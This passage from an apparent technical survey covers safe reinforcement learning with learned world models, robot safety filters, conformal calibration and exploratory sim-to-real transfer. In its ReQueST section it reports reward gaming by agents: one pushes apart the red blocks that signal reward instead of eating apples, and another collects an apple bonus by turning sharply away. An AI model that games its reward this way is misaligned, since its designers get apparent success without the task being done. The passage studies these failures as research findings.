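Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tested ReQueST with real people. Their agent sees a 3D arena in first person, and its task is to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version the arena has no walls and the agent can fall off the edge. The "real" environment was still a computer program.

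Twenty contractors spent eight hours each moving around the arenas. They were asked to explore as thoroughly as possible, including near the edges, without falling off. The resulting 15,000 trajectories trained the world model. Labelling took another 10 person-hours. A contractor watched an imagined clip and drew a curve showing how well the agent was doing at each moment, rather than choosing among three labels. The curve had to drop to its minimum as soon as the agent came close to the edge. The first 500 clips showed random actions, and another 200 showed actions chosen for the highest or lowest predicted reward.

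For comparison, the researchers trained R2D2, a standard method that learns by trial and error without a world model. R2D2 learned to eat all three apples, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST's agent ate two apples on average, and its training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all by contractors who made mistakes while exploring.

To test this objection, Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording that contained a fall, retrained the world model, collected new curves from contractors and retrained the reward model. The agent's safety at test time didn't change significantly, so in this environment neither the world model nor the agent needed examples of falls. This is probably because the contractors marked the approach to the edge as bad, and the safe recordings include many approaches. The agent learned to turn back before the world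 model would have had to predict a fall.

Another version of the arena had a less obvious hazard. The environment signalled the agent's reward through the distance between two red blocks, so an agent could get more reward by pushing them apart, without eating anything. R2D2 learned to push the blocks apart. ReQueST's agent takes its rewards from the learned model instead, and it was the only agent that could do the task, although it touched the blocks fairly often in the smaller arenas.

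Its own reward also had a loophole. The researchers had added a hand-written bonus of 100 for eating an apple, triggered when the predicted reward rose and then suddenly dropped. The agent sometimes collected the bonus by walking up to an apple and turning sharply away, which it could do repeatedly.

The approval step was also weaker than the method intends. The learned simulator wasn't accurate enough for the researchers to check the finished agent for accidents before releasing it, and long rollouts sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. They instead chose the reward model's settings by how well the agent did in the "real" environment, which they acknowledge wouldn't be possible in a real application.

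### Dangers without a warning zone

The arena has a strip near the edge where the agent is still safe but a person can already see the danger. Rahtz and colleagues point out that some hazards have no such strip. If a robot is holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, the cup is safe until the gripper opens. People can't mark the moments before the drop as bad, because carrying the cup is the task. The model has to predict which gripper movements would break the cup.

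Recent world models for robots are poor at this kind of prediction. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered the movements in successful demonstrations, for example by releasing an object too early or gripping it too weakly. They ran the altered versions to see which failed, then tested whether world models could predict the outcomes. On one set of simulated tasks, a model with the standard training rated 80% of 484 failures as closer to success than to failure. The researchers also adapted a video model to a scene with a real robot arm, using only successful demonstrations. For 65 of 71 failed attempts to move a cup, an automatic image comparison classified the model's prediction as a success. Human raters were stricter. In a separate test of 15 failures, they counted 8 of the model's predictions as successes, while the image comparison counted 13.

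In a system like ReQueST, such a model would generate a clip in which a cup stays in the gripper. Because the error isn't visible in the clip, the labeller would truthfully mark the clip as good, and the reward model would learn that the movement is safe.

*Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025), however, shows that a video model fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations can still generate realistic failures, such as an arm that stops short of its target or drifts away after contact. These examples don't show how often the model generates such failures, and its earlier training may have taught it more about failure than the fine-tuning did. *WorldFailBench* (2026) found that even models whose predicted success rates tracked the real ones could still be wrong about which failures happened and when.

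To repair the model, Xu and colleagues propose training it on the altered movements together with their true outcomes. Across two tests on the real arm, the original model's predictions looked like successes for 27 of 30 failures, compared with 10 of 30 after retraining. This required 90 failed attempts on the arm, which is acceptable when a failure means a dropped cup. Retraining can also increase false alarms. On the simulated tasks, the share of successful movements rated as failures rose from 31% to 38%.

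Another way to get more training data from a few recorded failures is to reuse them in new scenes. *FailureGen* (2026) transfers the motion from a recorded failure into a new scene and has a world model generate the video. A failure detector trained with these extra videos caught 33 of 36 failures, compared with 28 for one trained on real recordings alone. The method still needs real failures to start from.

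### Letting the person drive

The most direct successor to ReQueST is DROPJ, described in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* by Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026). They accept that the recordings need to include past failures or controlled unsafe behaviour, and suggest ways to limit the damage, such as letting a vehicle roll gently into foam barriers or having the robot drop plastic cups instead of porcelain ones. For a catastrophe such as driving off a cliff, they would treat states close to the cliff as the unsafe ones, which again requires a warning zone.

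DROPJ also has a person, rather than an optimiser, decide what to imagine. In *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*, an earlier paper on the method, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues rebuilt ReQueST for Car Racing and used human labels. The optimiser took more than three minutes to compose each 50-step clip, so a person would have had to wait about 145 minutes for the 45 clips used for the best-scoring agent. In DROPJ, a person drives around inside the world model for about five minutes, deliberately making mistakes. When both methods used the same type of label, clips from these drives were more varied and produced agents with higher scores.

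The person then sees pairs of clips and says whether each one is safe and, if both are, which is better. Training gives more weight to the answers about safety. In ten test runs, the resulting car never touched the grass, while a version trained without the extra weight spent about 6% of its steps there. The safer car was slower, with an average return of about 2,100 compared with 2,400.

The method depends heavily on the person judging danger correctly. When Kazantzidis and colleagues corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs in which both clips were safe, DROPJ's car still stayed almost entirely on the road. The method was much less robust to wrong answers about pairs with an unsafe clip, and was somewhat robust only when no more than about 10% of those answers were wrong.

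## Recognising hazards the simulator has never seen: robot safety filters

In ReQueST and DROPJ, a person has to watch imagined behaviour and judge it. A network can learn to do this instead, given enough labelled examples. Recent robotics research uses such networks in two ways. One uses the network's judgements to train a safer policy inside a world model. The other leaves the policy unchanged and uses the network to check each action just before the robot carries it out. Both learn from recordings that include failures, so the main difficulty is recognising failures that the recordings don't contain.

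### Training on predicted collisions

*SafeDojo* (2026) trains a vision-language-action model entirely on predicted video. The policy makes 16 different attempts at the same task, and a world model predicts what the camera would show in each, eight movements at a time. Two networks then score the attempts. A success classifier estimates from each predicted frame whether the task is complete. A contact estimator uses the world model's internal state and the next eight movements to estimate the probability that the arm touches an obstacle at each movement. An attempt's reward is its average success score. Its risk score is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, so a brief collision still raises the risk score of a long attempt.

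Let $A^r$ and $A^c$ be the number of standard deviations by which an attempt's reward and cost exceed the average of the 16. Training makes the attempt's actions more likely if the following score is positive, and less likely if it is negative:

$$A = A^r - \eta A^c.$$

The multiplier $\eta$ sets how heavily cost counts against reward. After each group of attempts, with average cost $\bar c$, it changes to

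$$\eta \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \eta + 0.05\,(\bar c - 0.2)\big),$$

where 0.2 is the cost limit. If the attempts have an average cost of 0.5, the multiplier rises by 0.015, and it keeps rising until the cost drops below the limit. In principle, this saves the designer from having to guess the right weight in advance. But training lasts only 20 to 100 updates, so the multiplier has little time to move and its starting value matters a lot. On one test task, the policy completed 38% of runs without a collision when the multiplier started at 0.1, 58% when it started at 0.2 and 26% when it started at 0.6.

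All the collisions in the training data were simulated. Each set of four tasks had 750 runs with collisions and 750 without. To adapt the system to a real Franka arm, the researchers added 50 collision-free demonstrations per task. They then ran five tasks ten times each, with a box in the arm's way. The policy completed 38 of the 50 runs, 35 of them without touching the box. WoVR, the method of Jiang and colleagues, trains in a world model for task success alone. It completed 33 runs, but only 11 without contact. SafeVLA, which trains under a cost limit but without a world model, completed 18 without contact. These differences are large, though ten runs per task is a small sample.

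The simulated results are less impressive. On the obstacle layouts used in training, SafeDojo's policy completed 53% of runs without a collision, compared with 45% for SafeVLA. On new layouts the two were level, at just under 50%. Averaged across tasks, SafeDojo's policy hit something in 27% of runs on the training layouts and SafeVLA's in 29%, so most of SafeDojo's lead there came from finishing more tasks.

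Meeting the cost limit in imagination is also a poor predictor of how often the arm collides. On the one task for which *SafeDojo* reports a predicted cost, that cost was 0.10, half the limit, yet the arm touched an obstacle in 28% of test runs. The paper acknowledges that meeting the limit in imagination doesn't show that the real cost is within bounds. Once trained, the policy acts on the real robot without an approval rule.

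### States from which failure is certain

A *safety filter* supplies such a rule. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built one for a robot arm that handles an open bag of Skittles and must not spill them. Detecting a spill comes too late to prevent it, so the filter also has to recognise when the robot has pulled the bag up so sharply that sweets will fall out whatever it does next.

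It works on the world model's internal state $z$, the list of numbers into which the model compresses the camera images. People first label the recorded images that show a spill. A classifier $\ell(z)$ then learns to give failures a negative number and everything else a positive one. The *safety value* of a state is

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\Big\},$$

where $z'$ is the predicted next state after action $a$. The maximum picks the safest available action, and the minimum keeps the worst moment along the way. Suppose a spill scores −1 and any other state scores 1. If every action leads to a spill, the state's value is $\min(1, -1) = -1$, although nothing has fallen out yet. If even one action leads to lasting safety, the value is 1. A reinforcement learning algorithm approximates $V$ using imagined rollouts. It also learns a fallback policy, which chooses the action with the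 highest safety value.

When a policy or a human operator proposes an action, the filter predicts the next state. If that state's safety value is above a small margin, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over for that step.

After a trial with a simulated car, Nakamura and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm that had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. In one known accident, the classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when the outer blocks had fallen, but the safety value was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced the share with a toppled block from 36% to 20%, and all the other runs were completed safely. On a real arm, a policy trained to grasp a bag of Skittles by the wrong end spilled some in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four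 spills were of a single sweet. The filter's training data had included 150 recordings of spills.

### Imagined escapes

The same filter prevented spills from green and purple Skittles bags, though it had been trained only on red ones. It failed with bags of Classic and Peanut M&M's. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the image encoder recognised the M&M's bags as similar, but the part of the model that predicts movement had not been trained on their stiffer, papery material. One limitation they list is that the filter can protect only against outcomes the world model can predict, so the model needs some unsafe data (the same problem ReQueST had).

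In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) show how a safety filter can fail, using a simulated car that must stay out of two forbidden zones. The recordings never show the car entering one of them. When the world model predicts what happens if the car drives in, the imagined car jumps to a safe place elsewhere on the map. The safety value is therefore high, so the filter lets the car drive into the zone.

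Missing data can also make a filter too cautious. When Nakamura and colleagues trained a car's world model on recordings without any right turns, the filter classified states as unrecoverable if only a right turn could save the car. This error reduces performance somewhat, but it is less dangerous than predicting an escape that doesn't exist, which can cause a crash.

### Disagreement as a second kind of failure

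With a hand-written simulator, a designer can be cautious by randomising the physics and judging policies pessimistically. For a learned model, Seo and colleagues look for signs that it lacks data. Their method, UNISafe, trains five or ten small networks to predict the next internal state from the current state and action. Each gives a probability distribution $p_k$, and their disagreement is

$$u = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k),$$

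where $K$ is the number of networks and $H$ measures how spread out a distribution is. As in ReQueST, the disagreement is zero when the networks all give the same probabilities and large when they are sure of different outcomes. A block that is equally likely to fall left or right therefore doesn't raise $u$, as long as the networks agree about the odds.

The networks evaluate the step from one state to the next. A filter that checked only whether the predicted state looked familiar would miss the imagined escape, because the car ends up somewhere ordinary. In a test with a simulated car, such a filter classified 44% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe.

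UNISafe replaces the classifier's score $\ell(z)$ with

$$\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the highest disagreement allowed and $\kappa$ is a positive scaling factor. The score is negative if the classifier recognises a failure or if the networks disagree too much. The safety value then treats both in the same way, so the filter also turns the robot away from states that lead unavoidably into unfamiliar territory. If even the fallback action has high disagreement, the robot stops and asks for human help. In one demonstration the filter kept working after a small change in a block's colour, but it halted the robot when the scene looked very different from the training data.

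### Setting the threshold with 100 recordings

The filter's accuracy depends heavily on $\epsilon$. In the car test, UNISafe's threshold let 5% of unsafe states pass and accepted 93% of safe ones. Raising it by 0.3 let 56% of unsafe states pass. Lowering the original threshold by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states that passed only from 5% to 3%, and cut the share of safe states accepted from 93% to 85%.

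Seo and colleagues set the threshold by *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses the ranking of scores on held-out data. For a simulated block task they kept back 100 recorded runs. Each run gets one score, the level of disagreement that at most 5% of its steps exceed. They sort the 100 scores from lowest to highest and, for a confidence of 95%, take the one at position

$$\lceil 0.95 \times (100+1) \rceil = \lceil 95.95 \rceil = 96.$$

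Suppose the 96th score is 0.40. That becomes the threshold, and four of the 100 recordings score higher (if there are no ties).

The reasoning assumes only that a new run comes from the same source as the 100 recordings. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking. The probability that it takes one of the lowest 96, and so is no higher than the threshold, is 96/101, or just over 95%. An ordinary run of 100 steps may have up to five steps above the threshold, and about one ordinary run in 20 will have more than five.

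The 95% is also an average over all the calibration sets the researchers might have collected. For a real-robot task, they had only 30 recordings and aimed for 90%. With so few recordings, the true figure for a particular set could easily be 85% or 95%.

### Cars, blocks and a Jenga tower

The first experiment tested whether UNISafe could recognise a danger without any examples of it. The filter was trained on 1,000 drives that never entered the forbidden region, and it produced the 93% and 5% figures given above. The test was favourable because the training data ended at the boundary of the forbidden region, so the filter could detect the danger by detecting where its data ended.

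In the block task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three while leaving the top one resting on the bottom one. The recordings for this task included successes and failures. Seo and colleagues ran each filter from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Completed safely | Failed | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
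| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, counting noise as uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failures, but it overrode more than a third of the policy's actions and left more runs unfinished. The variant in the last row, which doesn't separate missing knowledge from ordinary randomness, had slightly fewer failures but blocked so many actions that the arm completed fewer tasks than with no filter.

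The researchers then varied the blocks' size, weight and friction. Failures rose to 52% without a filter and to 49% with the filter for known failures, so that filter helped little. With UNISafe, they rose only to 22%.

The real-robot test was a game of Jenga on a Franka arm, with 720 recordings, 90 of them failures. Seo and colleagues replayed the movements from 50 attempts that had toppled the tower. The tower fell in 82% of the replays with the filter for known failures, even though that filter had a wider safety margin, and in 8% with UNISafe. These replays measure only whether a filter prevents a collapse, so a filter that froze the arm would have scored 0%. The evidence that UNISafe also allows good moves is a demonstration in which a human operator tilted and extracted blocks freely until attempting something erratic. The blocks were arranged the same way throughout.

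### A limit on false alarms

The 95% guarantee limits false alarms, since a run like the calibration runs will rarely trigger the threshold. It doesn't cover how often the filter will catch a dangerous action. Seo and colleagues couldn't guarantee that rate, because doing so would require held-out recordings of situations that nobody has recorded. They say that the guarantee covers one component of the system and that the filter doesn't guarantee zero failures.

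A designer who does have examples of unsafe actions can instead limit how often the filter misses a danger. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, calibrate their filters on held-out unsafe actions. Suppose a classifier gives 100 of these a danger score, and the designer wants to miss at most 5%. The threshold is the fifth-lowest score, and the filter refuses anything that scores at least as high. A new unsafe action gets through only if its score ranks among the lowest five of the 101, which has a probability of just under 5%. This holds even for a poor classifier, though a poor one will refuse more safe actions. The new danger must come from the same source as the 100 examples, so the guarantee doesn't extend to a new kind of hazard.

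### When the networks agree and are wrong

UNISafe's networks learn from the same recordings, so they can all make the same mistake. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, tested this with a simulated car that travels 1.5 times as fast in a slippery zone. The world model had trained on 1,500 drives without the zone. The networks all predicted normal speed, so their disagreement stayed low across the whole map, even inside the zone. UNISafe didn't intervene in time, and the car hit an obstacle. The tray robot's slippery floor would cause the same problem.

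Seo and colleagues anticipated this kind of failure, warning that a model can be biased even in familiar situations and that networks trained separately from the world model may not capture its true uncertainty. The rule for halting the robot doesn't help, because it also depends on disagreement.

After each step, Cao and Bansal's filter measures its prediction error by comparing the predicted internal state with the one inferred from the new camera image. It uses recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction, then judges the proposed action by the lowest safety value it finds within that radius. The filter adjusts towards a larger radius when an error exceeds the current one, and towards a smaller radius when predictions are accurate. In the slippery zone, the errors rose immediately, the radius grew and the filter steered the car away in time.

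This method has a guarantee that doesn't require new data to resemble old data. With a target of 10% and an adaptation rate of 0.05, the share of steps whose error exceeds the radius will be within 1.9 percentage points of the target after 1,000 steps. Cao and Bansal also cap the radius, and the guarantee for the capped version again assumes that a new run resembles the calibration runs. Both guarantees cover prediction errors, not accidents. The filter also needs a prediction error to occur before the danger arrives, so that it has time to react. The car had time to turn after it began to slip, but if the first wrong prediction is the accident itself, the only protection is the filter's wide starting radius.

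Some hazards don't show up in camera images. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) gives the example of a cooking robot with an ordinary colour camera. The images may not show that a pan is overheating. They will show a spill once it happens, but the robot can't predict the spill if it can't see whether the bottle is full.

### Unfamiliar but safe

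UNISafe cannot distinguish unfamiliar actions that are safe from those that are dangerous. In a second car experiment, the car had to avoid an obstacle in the middle of the map. Driving off the map was safe, but the world model had no data on it, so the filter would have treated it as a hazard. Seo and colleagues used the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty there, but a robot in a real kitchen would not have that information.

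A filter can also refuse safe actions because of how the world model compresses images. If the model gives a safe situation and a dangerous one nearly the same internal state, a filter that reliably refuses the dangerous one will refuse the safe one too. Mootz and colleagues measure this by sorting recorded actions into groups with similar internal states and movements. If 200 of 1,000 safe actions share a group with an unsafe one, a filter that makes one decision per group must refuse at least 20% of the safe actions to stop every unsafe one. They also compared three designs on a visual navigation task, each calibrated to miss the same share of dangers. One that used a separate image encoder trained only on safety labels refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals. Such an encoder can recover details that the world model discards, but not details missing from the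 camera image.

The more serious problem for an agent that is supposed to learn is that UNISafe steers it away from the situations it knows least about. Liu and colleagues, whose driving agent appeared in the Doom section, rewarded exploration where their predictors disagreed. UNISafe overrides the agent there, so the gaps in its data remain. Seo and colleagues suggest that future work use the disagreement as a reward for collecting new data, combined with some safe way of exploring. They also show that more data makes the uncertainty penalty less necessary. With 1,000 expert drives and 50 random ones, the filter for known failures classified 84% of states correctly (averaging its accuracy on safe and unsafe states), and UNISafe 93%. With 500 random drives, both reached 97%. But almost 7% of the data in that larger set showed the car inside the obstacle, and a working filter would have stopped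 those drives.

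## Using simulation to learn how to explore: transferring exploratory policies

A filter like UNISafe keeps a robot away from the situations it knows least about, whereas Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, proposed using a simulator to find policies that take the robot into situations worth learning about. Their method runs a varied set of these exploratory policies on the real robot and learns the task from the data they collect, so it doesn't rely on a policy trained in simulation being able to do the task in the real world.

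The idea is that exploring takes less precision than succeeding. A policy that pushes an object to an exact spot may fail if the simulated friction is slightly wrong, but one that bumps into the object from various sides will probably still hit it, and each bump shows how the object really moves.

### When the best simulated policy collects useless data

Wagenmaker and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game that works like a combination lock. In a simplified version, a machine has two buttons. "Stop" ends the run and gives a reward of 0.5 at the first step, and slightly less at each later step. "Continue" gives no immediate reward, but an agent that presses it 20 times in a row gets a chance at a reward of 1. That chance is 1/4 in the simulator and 3/4 in reality.

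In the simulator, the best policy is to stop at once, since 0.5 is more than 0.25. On the real machine, this policy earns 0.5 every time, as the simulator predicts, so its data give no reason to doubt the simulator. Adding some random button presses hardly helps. If the agent picks a random button on 20% of its steps, it presses "continue" 10% of the time, and the chance of pressing it 20 times in a row is $10^{-20}$. An agent that ignores the simulator and always presses at random reaches the draw about once in a million runs.

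A policy that always presses "continue" reaches the draw every time. It scores badly in the simulator, so nobody would transfer it to do the task, but a few dozen real runs of it would distinguish a 3/4 chance from a 1/4 chance. When Wagenmaker and colleagues ran their version of the game, they quickly found the best policy by transferring exploratory policies. Random exploration and the transferred task policy both failed throughout the experiment.

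Refitting the simulator to the new data doesn't solve the problem either. If a model updates its estimate for each action only from that action's outcomes, it keeps the simulator's estimate for every action nobody takes. Parikh and colleagues call this *lock-in*. They construct a case in which an untried action keeps getting better, and prove that the loss from ignoring it grows with the square of the running time, however often the operator refits the model.

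### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem covers tasks with $H$ steps, $A$ possible actions at each step and a reward between 0 and 1. The simulator and the real environment differ only in the probabilities of what happens after an action. The gap $\epsilon_{\text{sim}}$ is the largest difference between the simulated and real probabilities of any event at the next step.

Both environments must be *low-rank*, which means that the probability of the next state $s'$ has the form

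$$P(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i(s,a)\,\mu_i(s').$$

Roughly, every action in every state leads to a mixture of the same $d$ patterns of outcomes, and the *features* $\phi_i$ give the weights. If $d$ is small, an agent with data on all the patterns can make predictions about states and actions it has never tried. The number $\lambda$ measures how well policies in the simulator can cover all the features, and it is close to zero if some part of the feature space is almost unreachable.

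Suppose that

$$\epsilon_{\text{sim}} \le \frac{\lambda}{64\,d\,H A^3}.$$

Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the method finds a policy whose expected total reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible in the real environment, provided the number of real runs $T$ is at least

$$T \ge c\,\frac{d^2H^{16}}{\epsilon^8}\log\frac{H|\mathcal F|}{\delta}.$$

Here $c$ is a constant and $|\mathcal F|$ is the number of candidate value functions the learner chooses from. This set must be rich enough to represent the relevant calculations in both environments. The requirement is polynomial in $H$, but in some environments, transferring the best simulated policy and adding random actions takes on the order of $2^H$ real runs to get much closer to the optimum than the simulator's error allows. Random exploration without a simulator can take at least on the order of $2^{H/2}$ runs. More elaborate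 exploration methods avoid exponential growth even without a simulator, but usually need calculations that are hard to carry out in practice.

The guarantee is far from practical. For the lock game in the proof, the condition becomes $\epsilon_{\text{sim}} \le 1/(8192H)$, so with 20 steps the simulated probabilities can be off by at most about six in a million. $H^{16}$ is also larger than $2^H$ until the task is about 108 steps long. The theorem shows how the number of runs grows, but not that so many runs are feasible.

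The theorem also applies only where direct transfer already works well. By the undiscounted version of the compounding-error bound, the best simulated policy loses at most $2H^2\epsilon_{\text{sim}}$ in the real environment. Under the theorem's condition, this is at most $\lambda H/(32dA^3)$. Since $\lambda$ can't exceed $1/d$ and there are at least two actions, the loss is at most 0.4% of the largest possible total reward. The theorem shows that exploratory policies can remove this remaining loss. It doesn't cover the button game, where $\epsilon_{\text{sim}}$ is 1/2, or a robot whose transferred policy fails outright. Exploratory transfer works in the button game because the simulator models the first 20 steps exactly. Wagenmaker and colleagues leave open whether their condition is necessary.

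### How the proof works

For each step $h$ of the task, the method finds a set of policies that together cover all the simulated features at that step. Each simulated transition closely matches the real one, so a policy's chance of being in any given set of situations at step $h$ differs between simulation and reality by at most $H\epsilon_{\text{sim}}$. The policies therefore reach similar situations in the real environment.

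Covering the simulated features isn't enough, because the real features may differ. In one of the paper's examples, three of four actions have identical effects in the simulator, so a policy that tries only one of the three still covers every simulated feature. In reality, one of the two untried actions is better, and no amount of data from this policy would show which. The method therefore follows each exploratory policy up to step $h$ and then acts at random for the rest of the episode.

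Acting at random usually fails on long tasks, because the chance of finding the right sequence of actions shrinks exponentially with its length. The main lemma shows that the sequence can be short here. Call a situation unfamiliar if the exploratory data contain little information about its real features. Under the theorem's condition, no action leads to an unfamiliar situation with probability above $1/A$, where $A$ is the number of actions. With two actions, the chance of ten unfamiliar situations in a row is at most $1/2^{10}$, or about 0.001, so the learner can ignore longer stretches if it tolerates an error of that size. A random policy makes ten two-way choices correctly once in 1,024 attempts on average. The length of the stretch the learner must handle grows only with the logarithm of the task's length, which keeps the total number of runs polynomial.

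The resulting data cover nearly everything any policy is likely to reach. The learner can then estimate each action's value by ordinary least-squares regression, working backwards from the last step. Finally, the method tries both the learned policy and the best simulated policy in the real environment and keeps the better one.

### Touching, hammering and pushing

For robots, Wagenmaker and colleagues use neural networks and a less strict procedure. In the simulator, they train several policies together with a network that predicts, from the current state, which policy is acting. Each policy earns the task reward plus a bonus for being easy to identify, so the policies learn varied behaviour that stays fairly close to the task. On the real robot, soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learns from data collected by these policies and by its own policy.

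In the first robot test, a simulated arm had to touch a small hanging ball with chopsticks. A second version of the simulator, with different movement limits and twice the control frequency, stood in for the real world. There, the agent earned a reward only for touching the ball. The transferred task policy never touched it, so the algorithm had nothing to learn from. The exploratory policies touched it occasionally, which was enough for the algorithm to learn the task. Policies trained only to be different from one another did much worse. In a simulated hammering task, transferring the task policy did lead to learning, but learning was slower and the final success rate was lower than with the exploratory policies.

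The real-world test used a Franka arm that had to push a 75 mm puck from the centre of a table to its edge. The researchers spent about three hours training 15 exploratory policies in a simulator with randomised friction, then about 90 minutes training on the real arm. The arm learned the task in all six runs with exploratory policies and in none of the six with a transferred task policy. Training from scratch on the real arm did worse than either transfer method.

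The result is clear, but it comes from a single task, and the comparison depends on how well Wagenmaker and colleagues fine-tuned the task policy. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 real training runs on three robots and identifies another reason why such fine-tuning fails. The network that estimates the value of each action has learned from simulated outcomes. On the real robot it overrates some actions, the policy shifts towards them, and the robot ends up in states where the estimates are even worse. As, Tirumala and colleagues made fine-tuning stable mainly by continuing to train on the simulated data alongside the real data and by updating the policy less often and in smaller steps. Wagenmaker and colleagues also started with simulated data, but phased it out over the first 3,000 steps.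 Some of the six failures may therefore have come from unstable training, and a better-tuned task policy might have narrowed the difference.

Later work transfers other kinds of guidance. *Rapidly Adapting Policies to the Real World via Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2025) transfers the simulator's estimate of how promising each state is. The real robot earns extra reward for moving to a more promising state and looks only a few steps ahead. The simulator may be wrong about the exact movements needed but still be right that a raised hammer above a nail is progress. On real arms, this method reached 100% success at hammering and pushing within an hour of training, and 70% at inserting a table leg within two hours. Aljalbout and colleagues list exploration policies learned in simulation among the established ways to narrow the sim-to-real gap, and also describe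 using such policies to help measure the real system's physical parameters.

### No limit on harm

Wagenmaker and colleagues' method has no cost limit or approval rule. It runs a randomly chosen policy from the set each time it explores. In the puck experiment, the only protection is in the reward, which drops by 1 if the puck leaves the table and rises by 1 if it comes within 2.5 cm of the goal. The goal is at the table's edge, so the states the learner most needs to see are close to where the puck would fall off. A fallen puck does little damage, but the method would explore the same way with a more fragile object.

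The theory requires visits to dangerous states if they have features of their own. If every combination of state and action is a separate feature, $\lambda$ is limited by the combination that is hardest to reach. If the exploratory policies visit every combination in at least 1% of runs, and one of those combinations is driving off a ledge, then 1,000 real runs will include about ten falls or more. If the policies avoid the ledge, the coverage drops to zero and the proof no longer works. A designer could remove the ledge from the problem, but would have to know where it is. The theory also assumes that every run ends with a reset to the starting state, which isn't possible after the robot has been wrecked.

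### What is worth trying and what is safe to try

Informative states are often dangerous too, because both kinds tend to occur where the physics is hard to predict. Yin and colleagues give the example of a hammer hitting a nail, and As and colleagues give the example of tyre friction in a drifting race car. Real data are especially useful in such states because the simulator is least reliable there, but a mistake at high speed or high force can also do the most damage.

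The tray robot shows a second reason. Suppose the robot knows only that the tray tips at some speed between 1.0 and 2.0 m/s, with every speed in that range equally likely. It can observe only whether the drinks spill. The table gives the information gain in bits, where one bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds.

| Speed of the run | Chance of a spill | Information gain |
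|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m/s | 0% | 0 bits |
| 1.1 m/s | 10% | 0.47 bits |
| 1.5 m/s | 50% | 1 bit |
| 1.9 m/s | 90% | 0.47 bits |
| 2.2 m/s | 100% | 0 bits |

If the robot can observe only whether it spills, a run that can't spill teaches it nothing, and the most informative run spills half the time. But if it can also measure the wobble, as it did earlier, the run at 0.8 m/s narrows the tipping speed to a range 0.13 m/s wide. That provides about 3 bits of information with no risk of a spill, as long as the robot is right about how wobble grows with speed.

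A simulator can therefore be useful for finding what is worth trying but unreliable for predicting what is safe to try. In the button game, it correctly models how to reach the draw but gives the wrong odds for what happens there. That is fine for exploration, since the purpose of reaching the draw is to find out what happens. Now suppose the draw decides whether the machine catches fire, again with a chance of 1/4 in simulation and 3/4 in reality. The exploratory policy reaches the draw just as reliably, but the simulator understates the danger by a factor of three. Relying on that estimate could cause a fire, whereas a mistake about what is worth trying often just wastes a run.

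Parikh and colleagues' procedure for choosing experiments answers the two questions separately. It estimates what a test would gain using an optimistic version of the model, which gives actions with little data the benefit of the doubt. It estimates what the test would lose, which counts against the budget, using the model's best current guess. A designer worried about accidents rather than unsold stock would have reason to use a pessimistic estimate for the loss instead. (SOOPER, a method described in the next section, explores under a cost limit.)

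A budget also limits how much the operator can learn, because any test for a change at untried actions has a minimum expected loss, as the first section explained. Let $p$ again be the smallest loss from one trial if nothing has changed. Parikh and colleagues prove that, with a budget of $C$ at each of $k$ reviews and a model that still matches the original simulator, the chance of detecting the change exceeds the false-alarm rate by at most $kC/p$. If $C$ is 1% of $p$ and there are ten reviews, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate detects the change at most 15% of the time. To do better, the operator has to accept a larger expected loss or find a harmless measurement, such as the wobble of the tray, that reveals the same change.

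## Cautious policies from simulation as a fallback in real trials: SPiDR and SOOPER

An agent can explore within a limit on expected harm more easily if it starts with a policy that does the job slowly but safely. It can then try something better and return to the cautious policy before the expected harm grows too large. SPiDR and SOOPER, two methods from overlapping groups of researchers centred on ETH Zurich, can be combined to do this. SPiDR trains a cautious policy entirely in simulation, and SOOPER uses such a policy as the fallback while the agent explores in the real environment.

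### Averaging over many simulators

An engineer who doesn't know a floor's exact friction or a motor's exact strength can run many copies of a simulator, each with different values, and train one policy to do well across them on average. This is called *domain randomisation*, a standard way to prepare robot policies for the real world. To include safety, the engineer can require the policy's average simulated cost to stay within the cost limit.

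A policy can meet a safety limit on average across simulators and still exceed it in the real world. If a policy's cost is 1 in half of the simulators and 8 in the other half, the average is 4.5, which meets a limit of 5. But if reality resembles the second half, the real cost will be about 8.

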